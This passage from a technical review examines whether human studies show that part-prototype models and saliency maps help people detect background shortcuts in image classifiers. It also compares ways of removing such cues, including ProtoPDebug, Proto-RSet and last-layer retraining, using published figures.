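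They trained six part-prototype models on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and similar animals, all with a ResNet-18 backbone. As a baseline they added ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and groups those that a classifier network represents in similar ways. Their workers on Mechanical Turk, who first had to pass a qualification test, answered three questions:

- Does the prototype mark a relevant, identifying part of the subject and nothing else?
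- Does the matched patch in the new picture show the same thing as the prototype?
- Given the ten strongest prototypes, which class did the model choose?

The table shows the percentages of prototypes and of matches that people accepted, and the percentage of the model's choices that they predicted correctly.

| Model | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
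| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

When people had to choose between two models' prototypes, TesNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPNet also ranked highest, in that order. But for every model, people accepted fewer than half of the matches. A prototype can clearly show a wing and still match something else in a new photograph.

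ProtoTree is the clearest case of people missing the failures. They accepted nine in ten of its prototypes, although its prototypes were the least consistent in Huang and colleagues' comparison. A user who looked only at the prototypes would overrate it.

Davoodi and colleagues attribute the poor matches to the training objective, which requires an image to be closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones but doesn't require the matched patches to look alike. They trained a TesNet with only seven prototypes, one per class, and it reached about 88 per cent accuracy on the animals even though its matches looked very dissimilar.

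The high scores in the last column don't show that people understood how the models classify pictures. Each prototype came with its class number and a relative confidence, and participants had instructions to look at both. They could usually answer by finding the class number that appeared most often near the top, without looking at the patches. The test also included only pictures for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's choice, which was true of just 12 per cent of ProtoPool's decisions on birds.

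The question about prototypes is somewhat misleading for finding background failures. People were asked to reject any prototype that didn't mark the subject, so a prototype that clearly showed water would count against the model, even though a developer looking for shortcuts would want to see it. A high acceptance rate may mean that the model relies on the bird, or only that its prototypes make it look that way.

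### Predicting a model's errors from saliency maps

Far more experiments cover saliency maps than prototypes. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 of them, from 52 publications. Of the 47 that compared maps with no explanation, 55 per cent reported some benefit, 30 per cent some harm and 70 per cent some null result. (One study can report all three under different conditions.)

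The results depended heavily on the task. Maps rarely helped people classify pictures themselves, whether of everyday objects, bird species or medical scans. They did help people detect bias in the model, and Müller finds the evidence of benefits most consistent there. In tasks about the model, maps also tended to help more when its prediction was wrong.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the more careful prediction studies. Its 64 participants, who had a technical background, predicted whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, they saw 12 similar training pictures with the network's results, including three where it had missed the object and three where it had wrongly detected one. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those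 examples, but nobody saw a map for the picture they were asked about.

Participants predicted 60.7 per cent of the outcomes correctly with maps and 55.1 per cent without (p = 0.045). Answering "yes" every time would have scored higher, at 71 per cent, because the network classified 10 of the 14 pictures as containing the animal, but participants could not have known this.

Across both groups, participants predicted 79.4 per cent of the correct detections, 46.9 per cent of the false detections and 36.7 per cent of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the errors, 49.2 per cent for false detections and 43.8 per cent for misses, which probably describe only the group with maps. If so, nearly all the benefit of the maps came from pictures that the network got wrong.

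The maps also changed what people thought the network was using. Alqaraawi and colleagues sorted the features that participants named into those a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as legs or a saddle, and general ones, such as background, colour and image quality. Features of the first kind made up 83.9 per cent of those named by people with maps and 54.6 per cent of those named by people without. For horses, people mentioned the background more often when they had no maps. Nobody had established what this network relied on, so people with maps may have been right to mention the background less, or the maps may have misled them.

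*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) explains that errors are hard to predict because people expect the model to give the answer they would give themselves, which works only when the model is right. The 631 participants had to say which of two classes, such as "barn" or "flagpole", a ResNet-50 had chosen for a picture. The model was wrong on two thirds of the pictures.

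| | No explanation (%) | Maps and selected examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the choice, model right | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Predicted the choice, model wrong | 32.5 | 44.0 |

The separate analysis of maps across all participants showed the same pattern. Maps raised participants' odds of predicting correctly by about half when the model was wrong and lowered them by about 40 per cent when it was right. Maps made people more inclined to believe that the model would err, especially on pictures they found easy themselves.

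Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. The full explanation improved predictions by 11.4 points when the model was wrong and worsened them by 6.4 points when it was right, so it helps overall only if the model is wrong on more than about 36 per cent of pictures. Few classifiers in use are wrong that often. In a safety check, however, detecting an error may matter far more than avoiding a false alarm, so the explanation could be worthwhile at a much lower error rate.

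The study used whole training pictures as examples, two for each class. Well-chosen examples helped people predict the model's correct answers but had little effect on how well they predicted its errors. Prototypes also come from the training set, so they might similarly confirm right answers better than they expose wrong ones. This is a guess, because a prototype shows a patch that the model compares with the new picture, while Yang and colleagues chose their examples for how well they would teach.

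### Finding a cue that researchers planted

People may predict an error without knowing that the water caused it. To test whether people can identify the cause, researchers need to know which cue the model relies on, usually because they put it there. Müller lists only three studies that asked participants to report whether a model relied on an artefact.

The best-known study, by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Heat maps made participants more likely to report the bias and less likely to trust the model. Achtibat and colleagues (2023) found that heat maps helped people recognise when a model relied on an artefact, but were less helpful for recognising when it didn't. Been Kim and colleagues (2018) found that the maps didn't always let people tell whether a model used the image itself or a caption printed on it.

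Other studies measured diagnosis less directly. In two experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, participants rated how strongly they would recommend a model for sale. They recommended a biased model less strongly when they saw heat maps, but they didn't reject it outright. Shen and Huang (2020) asked people to work out which wrong label a model had given. People did worse with maps when the error came from a correlation with the background, even though a heat map ought to expose that kind of failure most easily.

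A prediction task can also show whether people have diagnosed the failure, if the test pictures separate the cue from the object. Someone who predicts that the model will call a husky in snow a wolf has probably understood the shortcut. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test in which participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. The test had 1,150 participants across all its scenarios and appears to be the experiment that Müller credits to Colin and colleagues (2022). Maps helped people predict the biased husky classifier and a model that classified two similar kinds of leaves, but not a model that often confused two species of fox. People given uninformative explanations predicted the model less accurately than people given none.

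Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) got a less encouraging result in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*. Their 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs, most of them with the help of a neural network's estimate. To produce faulty maps, Chu and colleagues trained a second network on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. Its maps often marked the background as well as the face. A third kind of map was random and avoided the face.

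| What participants saw | Average error (years) | How reasonable the maps seemed (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Photograph and estimate | 8.4 | |
| The same, with maps from the sound network | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| The same, with maps from the biased network | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| The same, with random maps | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The estimate improved people's guesses, but none of the maps changed them significantly. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close a person's guess was to the estimate, and trust didn't fall significantly either. A few people noticed the problem, and one described the highlighted areas as "totally out of whack, like on the wall".

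The experiment leaves open whether people can recognise a background-biased model. Every estimate came from the sound network, even those shown beside the biased network's maps, so participants who kept relying on the estimates were being sensible. One of them remarked that the model recognised faces poorly but that its ages sounded mostly right. Using the same network's estimates throughout isolates the effect of the map well, but it also means the experiment can't show what people do when a strange map comes with strange predictions.

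Two recent studies come closer to testing diagnosis, but neither compares the two designs. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) used data sets with known spurious correlations and had users mark the concepts that a model shouldn't use. One of their two models, PIP-Net, presents concepts as image patches, and the other presents them as words. Marking a background patch comes close to naming the cue, but Enouen and Galhotra collected the marks to retrain the model. *ConEx* (2026) asked 58 people whether they could recognise the concepts that an explanation highlighted and describe them in a word or two. People can understand such an explanation, and agree that a patch shows water, without necessarily noticing that anything is wrong.

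Researchers do not seem to have tested, in 2025 or 2026, whether people can find a planted background cue in both a part-based and a global pooling model. They could do this with existing materials by training ProtoPNet and a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, training both again on birds with unrelated backgrounds, and asking people what each of the four models relies on. The models without the shortcut are essential because, without them, a participant could get a perfect score by answering "the background" every time.

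### Who took part and what they saw

At least 62 per cent of the studies in Müller's review used laypeople. Experts in the subject of the pictures took part in 9 per cent and AI experts in 6 per cent, although developers are most likely to look for a shortcut. In interviews, professional developers said maps help them form and test ideas about what a model uses. They also tended to stop searching once a few pictures seemed to reveal a problem.

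Most participants in the bird studies could not tell one sparrow species from another. Kim and colleagues wanted this so that people would not answer from their own knowledge. Their lack of expertise makes it much harder to judge a prediction, but it should matter less for noticing a background cue, because anyone can see that a patch shows water. People do need expertise to decide whether the water is a shortcut or fair evidence for that species.

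Kim and colleagues also chose what participants saw. ProtoTree's full explanation, with up to ten decisions, overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so the researchers showed the earlier decisions already made and asked participants to make only the last two. They simplified ProtoPNet's display too, but the ProtoPNet studies still took about twice as long as those with Grad-CAM. Someone inspecting a real model has to choose which pictures and prototypes to look at, and may never come across the crow over the sea.

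Finally, most of the evidence comes from older networks. ResNets and VGGs account for nearly two thirds of the studies in Müller's review. With a vision transformer, a map can highlight the water even when the model relies on the bird, so people who have learned to distrust maps that highlight the background might reject a sound model.

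## Removing a background cue from a trained model

If a user finds a patch of open water among a part-based model's gull prototypes, they can identify exactly what to remove. A global pooling model has no single item to delete, because the water's influence is spread across thousands of weights in its last layer. But there is little evidence that this difference makes part-based models easier to repair. Deleting prototypes has brought small gains or none, and deleting a learned part has helped mainly in a model with early masking. Developers can repair an ordinary ResNet-50 by retraining only its last layer, provided they have pictures in which the background doesn't predict the label.

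### Marking prototypes as wrong

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced ProtoPDebug, which corrects a ProtoPNet in rounds:

1. For each prototype, the program shows the user the five or ten training pictures that match it best, with the matching area highlighted.
2. If a match looks wrong, the user marks it. The program cuts out the area that holds 95 per cent of the activation and adds it to a list of forbidden patches, for one class or for all of them. The user can also mark good patches to keep.
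3. Training resumes with two extra terms, and the user inspects the new prototypes. The rounds end when nothing looks wrong.

The new training objective is to minimise

L = L(ProtoPNet) + a·forget − b·remember.

The "forget" term is the highest similarity between any of a class's prototypes and any of its forbidden patches, averaged over the classes. The "remember" term is the lowest similarity between any of a class's prototypes and any of its patches worth keeping, also averaged over the classes. The constants a and b weight the two terms.

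In an artificial test with five bird species, every training picture of three species had a coloured square, and the test pictures had none. Marking one example of each square as forbidden, three in all, raised the model's test score to that of a ProtoPNet trained without squares. IAIA-BL, an earlier method in which people mark irrelevant pixels in individual pictures, did not reach that score even with masks for the whole training set. Forbidding a patch affects every picture that contains something similar. But the corrected model sometimes learned to use water instead, which nobody had forbidden.

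For natural backgrounds, Bontempelli and colleagues selected 20 species for which ProtoPNet relied heavily on the background, and corrected the worst five. The model's initial prototypes included branches and sky. After the first round of correction, one species' prototype moved from tree branches to a chain. After the second, the user accepted all ten prototypes. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers for a species that are right with the share of that species' pictures it finds. A perfect score is 1.

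| Species | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.62 |

More than half of the mean gain in F1 comes from the green violetear, a hummingbird. The share of prototype activation that fell on the bird improved more, from 0.72 to 0.88 based on the figures for single species (the paper's own average puts the starting point at 0.68). F1 may have improved less because the backbone stayed frozen, so the cells on the bird kept whatever information about the surroundings they already had.

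The repair also had a drawback, because Bontempelli and colleagues switched off the step that ties each prototype to a real training patch. That step pulled prototypes back towards the confounds.

ProtoPDebug was also tested on chest X-rays for COVID-19, where annotations on the images and differences in how they were taken partly revealed the diagnosis. The user marked only obvious faults, such as areas outside the body. After three rounds, F1 on X-rays from other collections had risen from 0.26 to 0.54. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images. If the score is an average over the two classes, a model that always answers "COVID" would get 0.26 and one that guesses at random would get about 0.49. On that reading, the model improved from about the level of a constant answer to slightly above chance.

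### Learning from ratings

ProtoPDebug needs a person to judge the prototypes of every new model. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) describes R3-ProtoPNet, which instead trains a second network, the reward model, to imitate people's ratings. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how well a prototype's highlighted area covered the bird, from 1 to 5, with an optional point up or down for how characteristic the body part was. The training set held 500 matches, each rated by six people. From these ratings the researchers derived about 49,000 comparisons of which of two matches was better. The reward model got 90 per cent of new comparisons right.

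The repair then has three steps. Reweighing moves mediocre prototypes towards better patches by maximising the sum, over the pictures of the prototype's species, of

r / (100·d + 1),

where r is the predicted rating for that picture and d is the squared distance from the prototype to its nearest cell. This does little for a prototype of water, because its nearest cells also show water and have low ratings. Reselection deals with those. It discards prototypes with a very low average rating and tries random patches of the same species until one scores well enough. Finally, the whole model trains again with ProtoPNet's original objective.

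The table gives accuracy on bird photographs and the share of the strongest activation that falls on the bird, both in per cent.

| Backbone | Accuracy, original | After the first two steps | After retraining | On the bird, original | On the bird, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.6 | 50.4 | 79.6 | 63.1 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7 | 58.1 | 80.2 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.5 | 56.4 | 80.3 | 71.5 | 83.5 |
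| DenseNet-121 | 79.6 | 54.7 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 89.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 79.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 |

Accuracy collapses after the first two steps because the rest of the network has not adapted to the new prototypes. Retraining restores it, and four of the five models end up 0.8 to 2.0 points more accurate than they started. The share on the bird hardly changes during retraining, even though the original objective could have pulled the prototypes back onto the background.

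It's less clear that the ratings caused the extra accuracy, because the comparison includes no ProtoPNet that had the same additional training without them. Li, Netzorg and colleagues also didn't test any model on changed backgrounds, so their result shows that the prototypes were better placed, but not that the models made fewer background errors. For DenseNet-121, the measure of how well prototypes were placed on the bird rose by 23 points, while accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

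Repairing the models with too few ratings lowered their score. An ensemble of the original models scored 82.9 per cent, but it scored 77.7 per cent after a repair based on 100 rated matches. The repair needed about 300 rated matches to equal the original score.

### Deleting prototypes without retraining the network

The simplest repair is to set a prototype's weights to zero, but the remaining weights were tuned to work with that prototype. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, let the other weights adjust. Their tool, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and finds all the final-layer weights that keep the training loss within, say, 10 per cent of its minimum. Close to the minimum the loss is roughly quadratic, so these weights form an ellipsoid. Deleting a prototype restricts the choice to the slice of the ellipsoid where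 that prototype's weights are zero. If the slice is empty, the tool reports that the prototype can't be removed within the loss limit.

Suppose a gull model has one prototype for open water and one for breaking waves, which usually match the same pictures, and both have a weight of 1. Let the loss rise by

½(u² + 1.6uv + v²)

when the two weights change by u and v. Setting the water weight to zero and leaving the other alone (u = −1, v = 0) raises the loss by 0.5. If the wave weight may rise to 1.8, the loss rises by only 0.18. The tool would choose something like the second solution. The water patch disappears from the explanation, and the waves take over its work. Donnelly and colleagues show a real case in which deleting one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. The user has to keep checking what has taken over.

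Donnelly and colleagues tested the tool with 31 people recruited online. The model had been trained on pictures of 200 bird species, 100 of which were each marked with a square in a different colour. Participants were asked to remove every prototype that showed only a square. They spent 34 minutes on average and removed 81 of 1,509 prototypes, although the researchers had counted only 27 clear cases. The researchers then tried four ways of repairing the model based on each person's choices and measured its accuracy on pictures without squares.

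| Repair | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights set to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Weights set to zero, last layer retrained | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Proto-RSet is much faster and far more predictable than ProtoPDebug. It also left fewer prototypes focused on squares. When both methods used the choices of one participant who had found all 27 clear cases, 7 such prototypes remained after Proto-RSet and 21 after ProtoPDebug.

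But none of the repairs reliably made the model more accurate. The test pictures had no squares, so a prototype that matches only squares had little to match, and removing it could not add the bird features the network had failed to learn. A better test would put squares of the wrong colour on the test pictures, so that the faulty prototypes would cause errors.

The users' task was also relatively easy, because they knew what the fault looked like and a coloured square is much easier to recognise than a natural background cue such as foliage. Even so, the researchers rejected 20 of 51 submissions for missing nearly all the clear cases or removing too many sound prototypes.

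Working with photographs of skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues themselves identified 10 of 21 prototypes as lying off the lesion or duplicating another. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. Proto-RSet blocked the removal of the tenth, which also looked confounded, and when the researchers forced it, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent. They present this block as a useful safeguard against changes that conflict with the data.

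The opposite reading is also possible, because the tool protects whatever the training loss depends on, whether that is a real symptom or an equally strong shortcut. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the drop of 12.5 points doesn't show which of the two it protected.

PIP-Net should allow similar edits, because its class weights are never negative and a user can switch a prototype off. *PIPNet3D* (2024), a version of PIP-Net for brain scans, cites a 2023 workshop paper by Nauta, Hegeman and others on correcting PIP-Net on medical images. However, a user can only edit a model that has learned usable prototypes. In tests for *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a PIP-Net trained on chest X-rays gave meaningful predictions for only 2 of 14 labels, "no finding" (AUC 84 per cent) and "support devices" (61 per cent). The other 12 scored zero on every measure. An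 AUC of exactly zero would mean a perfectly reversed ranking, so those zeros probably reflect collapsed outputs and don't show how well the design could do with better training.

### Deleting a learned part

iFAM's parts are shared by all classes, so a user can delete one from every picture at once. Aniraj and colleagues tried this on the eight-part model for cats and dogs, in which one part had captured indoor furnishings. They removed each part in turn. Without the furnishings part, accuracy in the worst group rose by about three points, while removing any other part had no effect or did harm. On the chest X-rays, the part to remove was the one over the middle of the chest.

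A second edit works on single patches. For each part, the program records how far the part's patches in the training pictures lie from its prototype. At test time, it treats a patch as background if it lies farther from the prototype than 99 per cent of those training patches. This catches unfamiliar objects that the selector has wrongly marked as part of the animal. The table also includes the same edits to PDiscoFormer, which applies its masks late.

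| Model | MetaShift, worst group (%) | X-rays, average AUC (%) | X-rays, worst-group AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFAM, 8 parts | 78.8 | 92.1 | 65.9 |
| One part removed | 81.7 | 90.6 | 67.3 |
| Part and doubtful patches removed | 83.0 | 91.1 | 69.0 |
| PDiscoFormer | 75.5 | 92.6 | 48.1 |
| One part removed | 76.8 | 92.6 | 48.1 |
| Part and doubtful patches removed | 76.8 | 92.6 | 48.2 |

These gains are more trustworthy than similar differences between separately trained models, because the edits change neither the network's weights nor the test images. On the X-rays, the edits lowered average AUC by one point, as expected if drainage tubes had been helping the model classify the easier patients.

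The edits did little for PDiscoFormer, probably because other cells still contain information about a part after it is deleted. Suppose a dog lies on a sofa, and the sofa adds 3 points to the score for "cat". One point comes through the cells that show the sofa, and 2 come through the dog's cells, which picked up information about the sofa in earlier layers. Deleting the furnishings part from a late-masked model removes 1 point and leaves 2. Deleting it in iFAM removes all 3, because the second network then processes no sofa patches. Wang and Lu found that most of a cue's influence had left its own location by the last layers, which suggests that such a split is realistic.

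The comparison is imperfect because each model learned its own parts, and PDiscoFormer may have had no single part as clearly at fault. But the explanation also fits the weak results of late masking with human outlines.

On its own, removing doubtful patches helped less. It added 0.5 to 1.1 points on birds with foreign backgrounds. On Waterbirds, it added 0.4 points with the 99 per cent threshold but subtracted 0.4 with a stricter 97 per cent threshold.

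Repairing the eight-part model worked less well than starting with four parts. The unedited four-part iFAM scored more than five points higher on MetaShift's worst group.

### Retraining only the last layer

Global pooling models have no parts to delete, but their last layer weights averaged features, some of which respond to the bird. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) examined how much information about the object a biased network retains. They trained ResNet-50s on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each on birds against land and water backgrounds and on the same kind of birds against plain grey.

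| Training pictures | Worst group, land and water (%) | Worst group, grey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95 per cent | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in all | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row is less accurate than chance on its hardest group, yet it recognises birds almost perfectly once the background is removed. It had learned what the birds look like but gave too much weight to the background. Training on cut-out objects may not solve this problem, because the network in the last row saw no backgrounds during this training and was still badly misled by real ones.

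Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class scores for a Waterbirds picture are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a duck contributes 2 points to "waterbird" and a forest contributes 3 to "landbird", the classifier labels the picture "landbird". Shrinking the forest's contribution below 2 would correct the label without changing the features.

Deep feature reweighting uses a small set of new pictures with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. The developer passes them through the frozen network, stores each picture's averaged feature vector, and trains a fresh linear layer to predict the label from these vectors. Water now appears with each type of bird half the time, so features that respond only to water no longer help predict the label, and their weights shrink.

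Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining the last layer matches or beats the best methods of the time on standard tests of spurious cues. One of those methods, Group DRO, trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. It reaches 90.6 per cent on Waterbirds in Aniraj and colleagues' list, so the gain from last-layer retraining over 73.8 per cent must be substantial. Retraining the last layer of large ImageNet models also made them rely less on backgrounds and textures, and took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

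The method can only reweight what the network has learned. In another test, the top half of each picture showed a simple digit and the bottom half a car or a truck. When the digit agreed with the vehicle in 99 per cent of the training pictures, a new last layer could still identify the vehicle. Kirichenko and colleagues don't extend this finding to the case in which the digit always agreed and the vehicle was much harder to learn. The new layer should also be trained on pictures that weren't used to train the network, since reusing the training set worked noticeably less well.

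Other repairs for global models change the training pictures. Xiao and colleagues trained on random backgrounds, and several later methods also paste objects onto mismatched scenes. MaskTune (2022) uses the model's own heat map, which nobody has to inspect, to cover the regions that mattered most, then trains the network to find other evidence. In Aniraj and colleagues' list, it reaches 86.4 per cent accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds, four points below Group DRO, but it doesn't need background labels for the pictures.

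### Comparing the costs

| Repair | Human inspection | Labels or masks beyond the class | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug | Every prototype, each round | None | Everything after the backbone |
| R3-ProtoPNet | Ratings of 300 to 500 matches | None | Whole model |
| Proto-RSet | Every prototype | None | None (new last-layer weights in seconds) |
| iFAM's edits | A few pictures per part | None, if the user picks the part by eye | None |
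| Last-layer retraining | None | Background type, for a small balanced set | Last layer |
| Swapped backgrounds | None | Object outlines or boxes | Whole model |

With prototypes and parts, a developer does not have to name the cue in advance. To build a balanced set, someone must already suspect that water matters and must find pictures of gulls on land, which can be hard for rare classes. Once the cue is known, labelling is quick. At three seconds a picture, a person could sort about 670 backgrounds into land and water in the 34 minutes that Proto-RSet's users spent removing squares.

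The two approaches could be combined, since ProtoPNet also ends in a linear layer. A developer could use the prototypes to find the cue and then refit that layer on balanced pictures. This would shrink the weight of the water prototype and of any other prototype that responds to water, including one whose box lies on the beak. In the published tests of prototype editing, the last layer was instead refitted on the biased training pictures, where the background cue still helps predict the label.

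A direct comparison would involve training ProtoPNet and a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, then training a new last layer for each on the same balanced images. Users who don't know what the fault is would repair a second copy of the ProtoPNet. Each repair would get the same amount of human time, and the results would be compared by worst-group accuracy. None of the studies of ProtoPDebug, R3-ProtoPNet or Proto-RSet reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds or a background gap on ImageNet-9, and the tests of iFAM's edits don't include a global pooling model repaired with similar effort.
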